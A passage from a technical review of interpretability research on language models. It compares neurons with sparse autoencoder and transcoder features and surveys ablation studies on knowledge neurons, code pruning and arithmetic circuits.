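The share of neurons with a single meaning depends heavily on what counts as a single meaning. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by applying the same test to neurons and to the features of a sparse autoencoder, since they can then see which do better without agreeing on a passing score. In 2023, learned features did much better than neurons in such comparisons. Later comparisons have found a smaller gap, and in a few, neurons did better.

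### How a larger dictionary could undo superposition

The learned directions from which an SAE rebuilds an activation vector $x$ form its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\Big),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$, which is never negative. The squared distance measures the reconstruction error. The sum over features is an L1 penalty, which grows with their total activation, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Every direction has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could halve all the activations and double the directions, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser.

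If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the dictionary needs more directions than there are neurons. The pentagon in the toy models, for example, has five features in two dimensions, so no rotation of two directions can match them all. A dictionary with five directions can, but it also allows many exact descriptions of each vector. If only feature 2 is present, with the value 1, its neighbours, features 1 and 3, would produce the same vector if both had the value 1.62. The total activation is 1 for feature 2 alone and 3.24 for the mixture, so the penalty favours the correct description. This works only if few features are present at once, which is also the condition under which superposition is useful in the toy models.

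Finding the sparsest description of a vector is computationally intractable in general. An SAE instead estimates all its feature activations in one step, much as a feed-forward layer computes its neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model can't access.

The L1 penalty has the side effect of making the SAE underestimate every feature. If a feature's true value is 1 and the SAE gives it the activation $a$, the loss is $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. Many newer designs instead limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

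Transcoders use the same designs, but $x$ is the feed-forward layer's input and training minimises $\lVert \mathrm{FFN}(x) - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. A neuron also has both, so one can compare a feature with a neuron weight by weight.

### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

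Bricken and colleagues studied a layer with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096 features. They left out 460 of those features, which were either never active in 100 million examples or active less than once in a million tokens.

One of the team, Adam Jermyn, rated a sample of neurons and features without knowing which were which. To avoid judging them only by their strongest activations, he rated examples from evenly spaced intervals between zero and each unit's maximum, 412 intervals in all. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. Features also scored higher in automated tests. Claude, Anthropic's language model, used a description of each unit to predict which tokens the unit promotes, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons,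 compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for Arabic script that inspecting neurons one at a time would not have revealed. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, in which Arabic is a tiny part. The feature's direction has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. The researchers chose this feature because it was easy to check, so it shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

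These ratings are good evidence about this layer, but they come from a single rater and depend heavily on weak activations, since half of the intervals lie below half of a unit's maximum. Training an SAE sets many weak activations to zero, while the comparison left the neurons' weak activations in. A fairer comparison would have removed them too.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the most capable models, and Gao and colleagues applied them to GPT-4. By then, many researchers hoped to eventually use SAEs to list all the features in a model.

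### Dictionaries that disagree

Such a list makes sense only if a model has one correct set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

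Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a feed-forward layer in Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One, which a researcher who trained only the other SAE would have missed, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

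How much SAEs disagree depends on how they are trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, and more after longer training, but less with larger dictionaries. Earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which trained dictionaries on their effect on the model's output, also reported that its runs were robust to the seed, though it compared only two.

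Features that fail to recur across SAEs may still reflect real structure in the activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in a new SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. But in artificial data with known features, SAEs with different seeds recovered the same small subspaces and divided them into different directions. This can happen when two features span a plane and the data don't favor any particular pair of axes, so that different SAEs recover the same plane but represent it with different axes.

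Neurons are more stable units than SAE features for studying a single model, because reading them requires no further training. They are less consistent across models. Only about 1% of neurons in GPT-2 Medium were universal by the criterion of Gurnee and colleagues. SAEs may still find properties that many models share. When Bricken and colleagues trained the same one-layer transformer from different starting weights, an SAE on the second model had an Arabic feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature from the first.

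### Good scores on untrained models

Another way to check an interpretability method is to apply it to an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge which highlighted tokens activated the feature.

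In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, and measures of reconstruction were often similar. In a further control where every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, the descriptions did little better than chance. This suggests that descriptions can score well for a random transformer because, with consistent token vectors, it still carries information about which token it is processing. An SAE can then find a feature for a token such as "file", which is easy to describe.

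Heap and colleagues confirmed that the features of trained and random models differed in kind by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to individual tokens in later layers, while in random models they remained tied to one or a few. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model in 2023, many of the resulting features also responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The scores did separate trained from random weights in that small model, but Heap and colleagues found that this gap narrows as models grow.

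A high score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute, which weakens any argument for learned features that relies on average description scores alone. The Arabic feature has further support, because the model predicted Arabic text less well when Bricken and colleagues removed the feature.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries add new features and also *split* the features of smaller dictionaries into several narrower ones. One dictionary in the 2023 study has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. No dictionary size is obviously the right one, so the number of features reflects the researcher's choice as well as the model.

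In *absorption*, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". If the two directions are at right angles and both features have the value 1, the total activation is 2. A single direction that combines them represents the same vector with a total activation of 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours a "lion" feature that includes the initial letter and a "starts with L" feature that is inactive on "lion". Anyone using the general feature to detect words starting with L would miss some of them because of the SAE's penalty rather than anything in the model.

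Absorption explains at most part of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their SAEs for feed-forward layers, although the usual measure may not suit those layers.

### The same benchmarks for both

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye and colleagues ran neurons through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. These are some of the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

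| Units | Absorption (lower is better) | Accuracy of small probes | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.087 | 0.846 | 0.70 |
| Transcoder features | 0.025 | 0.854 | 0.64 |
| All neurons | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1 |
| Ten largest neuron activations per token | 0.000 | 0.768 | 0.16 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.007 | 0.798 | 1 |

Neurons perform nearly as well as learned features on probing. The gap is even smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where neurons score 0.876 and the SAE scores 0.879. People who rated samples of both found units with a conceptual meaning almost equally easily in each.

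But it's hard to conclude much from the near tie, because an untrained model's neurons (last row) also score 0.798 on probing, so the test leaves little room to distinguish good units from bad ones. The untrained neurons also have less absorption than the SAE, so low absorption alone can't be a sign of good features. The trained model's neurons do well only if the probe can use all of their activations. With just the ten largest on each token, they score below the untrained model's. As written, the top-ten rule also discards strongly negative activations, so it may leave out many neurons at their negative pole.

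Ye and colleagues then looked for neurons that resembled a transcoder's features, and found none for most of the features. They suspected that transcoders create new features instead of representing the layer's own. Their comparison counted every feature equally, however often it was active, which greatly affects the result.

### Two input directions per neuron

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. All of these models have gated layers, in which each neuron has a gate vector $g$ and an up-projection vector $u$. A transcoder feature has only one encoder direction, so Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to work out what to compare it with.

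For large gate values, Swish and similar functions leave their input almost unchanged, so the activation is roughly the product of the two dot products. This product is also a difference of squares:

$$(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\big((g+u)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((g-u)\cdot x\big)^2\Big].$$

An input along $g+u$ therefore makes the activation positive, and one along $g-u$ makes it negative. Neuron 2 in the toy layer at the start of this report has the gate vector $g=(0,1)$ and the up-projection vector $u=(-1,0)$, so $g+u=(-1,1)$ and $g-u=(1,1)$. The input $(2,1)$ has a dot product of $-1$ with $g+u$ and $3$ with $g-u$. The formula gives $(1-9)/4=-2$, which matches the activation in the table.

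Shabalin and Piotrowski call these directions the neuron's *effective encoders* and treat the poles as two separate units with opposite output vectors. The two directions are at right angles if $g$ and $u$ have the same length. For 300 neurons sampled from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction that drove strong activations was close to the predicted one. The approximation applies only when the gate and up-projection values are both large and of similar size, so it describes strong activations much better than weak ones.

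### Neurons inside transcoders

A transcoder feature is a *neuron feature* if its encoder closely matches one of a neuron's effective encoders and its decoder closely matches the same neuron's output vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski required a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both matches, depending on the analysis. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so chance can't produce such a match. In most of the transcoders, these features also formed a cluster well separated from the rest.

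Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are more than ten times as active as the others on average. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they make up 9% of one dictionary and 64% of its activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures are 37% and 83%. This helps reconcile the study with that of Ye and colleagues. Most transcoder features have no matching neuron, but many of those active on a typical token do.

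The headline claim, that neuron features account for over half of all activations in late layers, is too general. Their average share over the second half of each model's layers, with a threshold of 0.7, ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded 50% for seven of the 13 transcoders. In the first half, it ranged from 10% to 46%. For two transcoders, the share was higher in the first half than in the second.

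A feature whose weights match a neuron's usually behaves like that neuron too. The neuron's activation predicts very well when its neuron feature is active, though the feature is active only about a third as often. Some features that researchers had found with transcoders also correspond to neurons. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that track how many characters a line of text already contains, which helps it predict line breaks. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest each followed a single neuron. But under a looser filter across all layers, only 27 of 142 such features were neuron features.

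A neuron that is missing from a transcoder may still be a real unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a learned copy recovers known units by training new gated layers to imitate an existing one with 10,240 neurons. Even a copy of the same size reproduced only 73% of the original neurons. A copy with an eighth as many neurons reproduced 0.9% but still accounted for about 85% of the variance in the output. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a learned layer has found the original's units.

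### What recurs and what doesn't

If neuron features reflect something in the model, they should reappear when a researcher trains the transcoder again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the starting weights, and compared their features:

| Features in the dictionary | Found with both seeds | Neuron features among these |
|---|---|---|
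| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger roughly doubled the number of stable features, to about the number of neuron poles in the layer (20,480). Two SAEs trained on the layer's output gave a similar result. With a looser definition of a match, 83% of neuron features recurred, compared with 1.2% of other features.

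Features differ from one seed to the next partly because TopK training leaves many of them close to their starting directions, which are random. The encoders of non-neuron features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, while neuron features retained almost no similarity to theirs.

This pattern doesn't extend to JumpReLU transcoders. In one with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred across seeds, and at most a fifth of those were neuron features. Most of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge they haven't worked out what the remaining stable features represent. Until someone does, the claim that neurons are the only reproducible structure in transcoders holds for only one training method.

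When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the transcoder's encoders near neuron directions, the share of encoders with a similarity of at least 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached a similar loss sooner. This shows that neuron directions are a good starting point for training. But if solutions with and without many neuron-like encoders have nearly the same loss, finding many of them after such a start can't show that the model itself is organised around neurons.

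### Matching the layer's slopes

A transcoder could produce the right outputs while responding wrongly to changes in its input, much as a staircase can follow the height of a ramp while being flat almost everywhere. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this with the *Jacobian*, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input coordinate on each output coordinate. For a transcoder it is

$$J = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} d_j\, e_j^{T},$$

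where $e_j$ and $d_j$ are the encoder and decoder directions of feature $j$. Since the sum has one term per feature, they could compute it separately for neuron features and for the rest. They then took the cosine similarity between each matrix and the real layer's Jacobian, treating both matrices as long lists of numbers.

For Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, while its other features together scored only about 0.05. In late layers, keeping an equal number of the layer's strongest neurons, without any training, matched or beat the full transcoder.

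Neurons have a built-in advantage on this test because the real layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. Even so, a feature that combined a few neurons the way the layer does should have raised the score, but the non-neuron features contributed very little. The test covers only small changes to the input, so an experiment that makes a large change by switching a feature off could give a different result.

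### Better reconstruction, worse predictions

Researchers often want to run a model with its feed-forward layers replaced by something sparser, and they judge the replacement in two ways. The *fraction of variance unexplained* measures how far the substitute's output is from the layer's output, relative to how much that output varies. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a substitute that always returns the average. The *KL divergence* compares the model's predictions before and after the replacement:

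$$\sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $q_t$ the new one. It is 0 if the predictions are identical.

Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 that neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same when they kept only the strongest neuron activations on each token. In Gemma 3 4B, the unexplained fraction was above 1. They then added a small correction, $\hat{y} = W y + b$, where $y$ is the output of the kept neurons and the trained matrix $W$ is the same for every token. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders in every model they tested, but the reconstruction was still worse.

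Squared reconstruction error weights all directions equally, but later layers may depend on some directions more than others. Suppose a layer's output is $(10, 1)$ and later layers use only the second coordinate. A substitute that returns $(10, 0)$ has a squared error of 1 but loses all the information those layers use. One that returns $(7, 1)$ has a squared error of 9 but leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Training a transcoder only to reduce squared error favors $(10, 0)$.

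The measures also rank transcoders differently. In one comparison, initializing the encoders with neuron directions raised the unexplained variance from 0.195 to 0.209 but lowered the KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

The evidence for neurons is weaker than it looks, though, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons won. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe no similar tuning for the transcoders, and a transcoder with the same correction might do better than the neurons. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* showed in 2024 that dictionaries can be trained on the model's output. The result does show that using neurons need not lead to the poor predictions Ameisen and colleagues observed,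 because one fixed linear map per layer removes most of the problem.

An average KL divergence, like an average loss, can hide failures on rare inputs, and transcoders have their clearest advantage over neurons on rare features.

### Word pairs

On 113 ordinary classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxic language, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested. The exceptions were tasks that involved recognising pairs of words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test with 1,500 pairs that often occur together. For each pair, the probe had to distinguish texts containing it from texts containing only one of its words.

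Neurons still scored well on this test. For each pair, Shabalin and Piotrowski also took the best single unit from the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. A neuron's activation could therefore separate the test's examples even though it was strongest on other text, as Gurnee and colleagues had found for "social security" in 2023.

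The size of this advantage depends on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained with an objective that rewards nested dictionaries of different sizes matched 21.7% of the pairs, while a plain TopK transcoder matched 2.6% and the neurons matched 0.6%. More neurons may also help. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons in the routed experts matched 20.1% of the pairs, far more than the neurons of either dense model.

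### Weaker activations and earlier layers

Transcoder features also keep a consistent meaning over a wider range of activations than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had it decide which unit a new text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range. This supports part of the 2023 verdict, that neurons look much more mixed when their weaker activations are counted.

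The weaker activations also carry some information. For each of 50 random neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski collected the 4,096 strongest activations in a million tokens and sorted them into 16 clusters by which other neurons were active. A language model that saw examples from two clusters could place a new text in the right one 93% of the time. Many neurons are therefore active in several distinguishable situations, and the other active neurons help tell these apart. The situations can still be related, so the clusters may not correspond to unrelated meanings.

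Neurons are also less useful in early layers, where few transcoder features match them. Early neurons may be more polysemantic, as the Pythia study suggested, which would make a transcoder less likely to copy them. But the starting weights and training method also affect how many features match neurons in these layers, so the low number of matches isn't a direct measure of polysemanticity.

### A colour spread over three neurons

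When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active on that word. Each also responds to other words, and only "red" fits all three. One neuron responds to "red" and "transparent", with further clusters for words such as "display" and "visibility". Another responds to colours in general and to the word "color". The third responds to words that sound or look like "red", including "ted" and "teddy".

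A TopK transcoder for the same model had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski could largely rebuild one feature's decoder from four neurons, with a weight of 0.68 on the "red" and "transparent" neuron, 0.38 on the colour neuron and smaller weights on two others. This combination had a similarity of 0.85 to the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. A researcher can use the feature as one clearly labelled unit instead of several neurons with overlapping labels.

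However, a transcoder from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, had no such combined feature among those important to this prediction, only neuron features for the same three neurons. One of these mixed "red" and "transparent" in the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski take the case as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity, but they are unsure to what extent the model itself represents features like these. Each neuron's output is added to the residual stream, so the neurons' combined outputs can favour "red" even if no later layer treats the combination as a unit.

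## Interventions: removing or changing single neurons and small groups

The texts that activate a neuron can suggest what it does, but they can't show whether the model depends on it. Researchers test this by ablating the neuron or changing its activation in some other way.

### Necessity, sufficiency and what to put in a neuron's place

Ablating a group of neurons tests whether the group is *necessary* for some behaviour. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on at least some of those neurons. Keeping the group and ablating the other neurons in the same layers tests whether the group is *sufficient*.

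A group can pass the test for sufficiency and fail the test for necessity, or the reverse. In the toy layer with three neurons, a later neuron stays inactive as long as neuron 1 or neuron 3 is present. Either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If both were required, each would be necessary but not sufficient.

The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation close to 5 on every token. Replacing that activation with its average changes almost nothing. Replacing it with zero removes a constant that later layers always receive, so the predictions may get much worse even though the neuron carries no information about the text. The two methods nearly agree for a neuron whose activation is 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, since its average is 0.1. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, chose zero because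 most feed-forward activations cluster around it.

When an experimenter ablates a neuron by replacing its activation with an average, the result depends on which texts the average covers. If a neuron has an activation of 4 on every arithmetic problem and zero elsewhere, its average over arithmetic problems is 4, so the replacement changes nothing on those problems. Its average over general text would be close to zero, and using that value would remove nearly all of its contribution. Ablating with the arithmetic average therefore identifies neurons that distinguish one problem from another, while ablating with the general average also identifies neurons that the model uses in the same way on every arithmetic problem.

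A third option, activation patching, takes the replacement from a different prompt. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory post based on about 20 hours of work, describes a test on Gemma-2-2B with two prompts whose answers were Austin and Sacramento. Patching a single neuron in layer 19 raised the probability of "Sacramento" on the Austin prompt from near zero to 15.4%. This shows that one neuron can have a considerable effect on a factual answer, but it is weak evidence about neurons in general because this neuron was a clear outlier in a search for influential ones.

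### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express particular facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They studied a version of BERT with 36,864 feed-forward neurons. For each fact, they used about nine differently worded prompts with the answer missing, and scored every neuron on each prompt by

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha .$$

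Here $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is $w$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons with high scores on most of a fact's prompts, to leave out neurons that respond to a particular wording.

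This left about four neurons per fact, most of them in the last layers. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, and facts of different types shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. By comparison, setting the neurons with the largest activations to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

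The 29% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method selects neurons for the same effect that the test measures. As the formula is written, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0)$, the drop in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. Web pages not used in the selection provide better evidence. A fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on pages that mention both Ireland and Dublin, with "Dublin" hidden, and 0.019 on pages that mention only Ireland, with a random word hidden. However, the hidden word also differs between the two sets, so the neurons might simply promote "Dublin" whenever it is the likely answer.

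Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole types of fact. For each type, they took the 20 neurons that recurred most often and set their output vectors to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the correct answers lower probabilities:

| Erased type of fact | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
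| Citizenship | 28 | 38 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The damage is clearly selective. But a perplexity of 1,450 means the model typically gave the correct birthplace a probability of about 1 in 1,450, so there was little knowledge to erase. Citizenship, which BERT handled best, was the hardest to remove.

### Facts or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They used sentences in which a noun requires either a singular word ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those"). The method found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones. The plural neuron was among the neurons selected for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun.

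Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely. This also held for words that were not used to find the neuron, such as "both", "several" and "every". But "scattered" also became less likely, although it is only more common before plural nouns and can precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words occur together, not a rule of grammar.

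Niu and colleagues also found that suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. A 29% fall in a fact's probability can also leave the model's answer unchanged, since an answer that drops from 60% to 43% may still be the most probable one. In an earlier test they cite, editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts.

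Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers contain "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. If the layers stored knowledge, they reason, editing a fact should also change what follows from it. But after an edit to one layer's weights made GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

This is a strong objection to the word "knowledge" but a weaker one to treating neurons as units. The plural neuron comes close to being separable in meaning, because a single description, "words that tend to come before plural nouns", covers both "scattered" and "these". Its small effect on the model's choices is a bigger problem, because it suggests that other parts of the model carry much of the same information.

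### Pruning one skill and measuring the damage to others

How separable a skill is also depends on what else a model loses along with it. Pochinkov and Schoots measured both. In their main experiment, they tried to remove a model's ability to predict code while preserving its performance on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text from which they filtered out most of the code. They scored each neuron by

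$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average } |h| \text{ on code}}{\text{average } |h| \text{ on other text} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron whose activation has an average size of 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3. Because the score compares a neuron with itself, the arbitrary scale of its activations cancels out.

Pochinkov and Schoots set the highest-scoring 2% of neurons to zero, recalculated the scores in the damaged model and repeated this 50 times. They recalculated because other parts of a model can take over after an ablation.

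Pruning reduced OPT-6.7B's accuracy on code more than its accuracy on other text. When accuracy on other text had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%, and when the drop on other text reached 20%, the drop on code was about 80%. Accuracy on code would have collapsed before accuracy on other text changed if the two used separate neurons, and both would have fallen together if they used the same neurons to the same extent. The decline was gradual, with no sign that pruning had exhausted a distinct set of coding neurons. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

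Feed-forward neurons were usually better targets than units inside the attention layers. These are the largest gaps, in percentage points, between the loss of accuracy on code and the loss on other text:

| Model | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention units |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

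Pythia is the only one of these models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills less separable, because it should encourage redundancy. But the models also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

These figures probably understate how separable the skills are. The score accounts for how active a neuron is but not how much it affects the output, so a better way of choosing neurons might do less damage to performance on other text. However, the model may have lost the ability to handle text formatted as code rather than its knowledge of programming, and Pochinkov and Schoots didn't test how quickly retraining would restore the skill.

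### Arithmetic with a few thousand neurons

Arithmetic is a narrower skill than coding, so it is easier to work out what each important neuron contributes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B and three other models on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They ranked neurons by replacing each one's activation with its activation on a different problem and measuring how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. They then kept only the highest-ranked neurons and replaced the activations of the others with their averages over arithmetic problems.

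To measure how much of the model's behaviour survived, they used a standard form of faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{N(\text{circuit}) - N(\text{nothing})}{N(\text{whole model}) - N(\text{nothing})},$$

where $N$ is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. For each operation, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer, or 3,200 in total, were enough for high faithfulness. This isn't the same as high accuracy. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, $N$ is 0.95, but the model still answers wrongly. The averages also preserve whatever arithmetic problems have in common, such as the expectation that a number comes next.

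Many of these neurons follow a simple rule, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active on subtraction problems with a result between 150 and 180. An automated procedure matched 91% of the top neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. It counted a match when the problems that activated the neuron and those that fitted the rule overlapped by more than 60%.

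Several neurons can together produce an answer that none of them computes alone. Suppose one neuron promotes numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes numbers from 140 to 160. Only 158, the correct answer to "226 − 68", is promoted by all three. Removing one of these neurons would have a describable effect, making the model less certain between a few candidates, but it would not remove a skill. Arithmetic operations also share neurons, and only about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

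### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a smaller group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by asking it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. To show this, they copied part of the residual stream from the month question into an unrelated addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

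The addition takes place in the feed-forward layer of block 18. Feucht and colleagues identified the directions in the residual stream that carry the sum and selected the neurons whose output vectors lie largely along them. This selected 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. Setting these 28 to zero reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, so they are largely necessary within this layer. They are also nearly sufficient within it, since setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced accuracy only to 86%. Most of that drop came from problems with two large numbers, for which the selection probably missed some neurons.

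The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group works like a clock with that many positions. For the sum 22, the 10-position clock points to 2, as it does for every number that ends in 2. The 20-position clock narrows these down to 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82, and the 50-position clock leaves only 22. Within a group, the neurons' output vectors point to different parts of the clock face, and adding these vectors gives the position of the hand.

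The smallest group has two neurons, which distinguish odd from even sums. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when two even numbers are added. When Feucht and colleagues set just these two to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The two output vectors point in almost the same direction, so the neurons would look like duplicates if only those vectors were compared, but they have opposite effects because one neuron's activation is always negative.

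These neurons can be separated by operation but not by subject, because questions about months, weekdays and hours depend on the same group as addition. The method selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28 it selected for addition. Removing the month neurons to make the model worse at calendar questions would therefore also damage ordinary addition.

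Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models use a collection of heuristics rather than a coherent algorithm, but the clocks look much more like an algorithm. The disagreement is partly about description, since a neuron that is active on even sums could be a heuristic in one account and part of a clock in the other. The tests also differ. Feucht and colleagues kept only 28 neurons in one layer and left the rest of the model intact, while Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons across many layers at once. The first test is easier, so fewer neurons should be expected to suffice.

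### Groups found without choosing a task

All of these searches began with a task a researcher had chosen, so they can't show how much of a model's ordinary behaviour depends on small groups of neurons. Shilov and colleagues ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together. Most of the prompts came from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

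For each prompt, they took the model's top prediction $\hat{y}$ and scored each neuron's influence on it at the last token by

$$\left| h\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right| .$$

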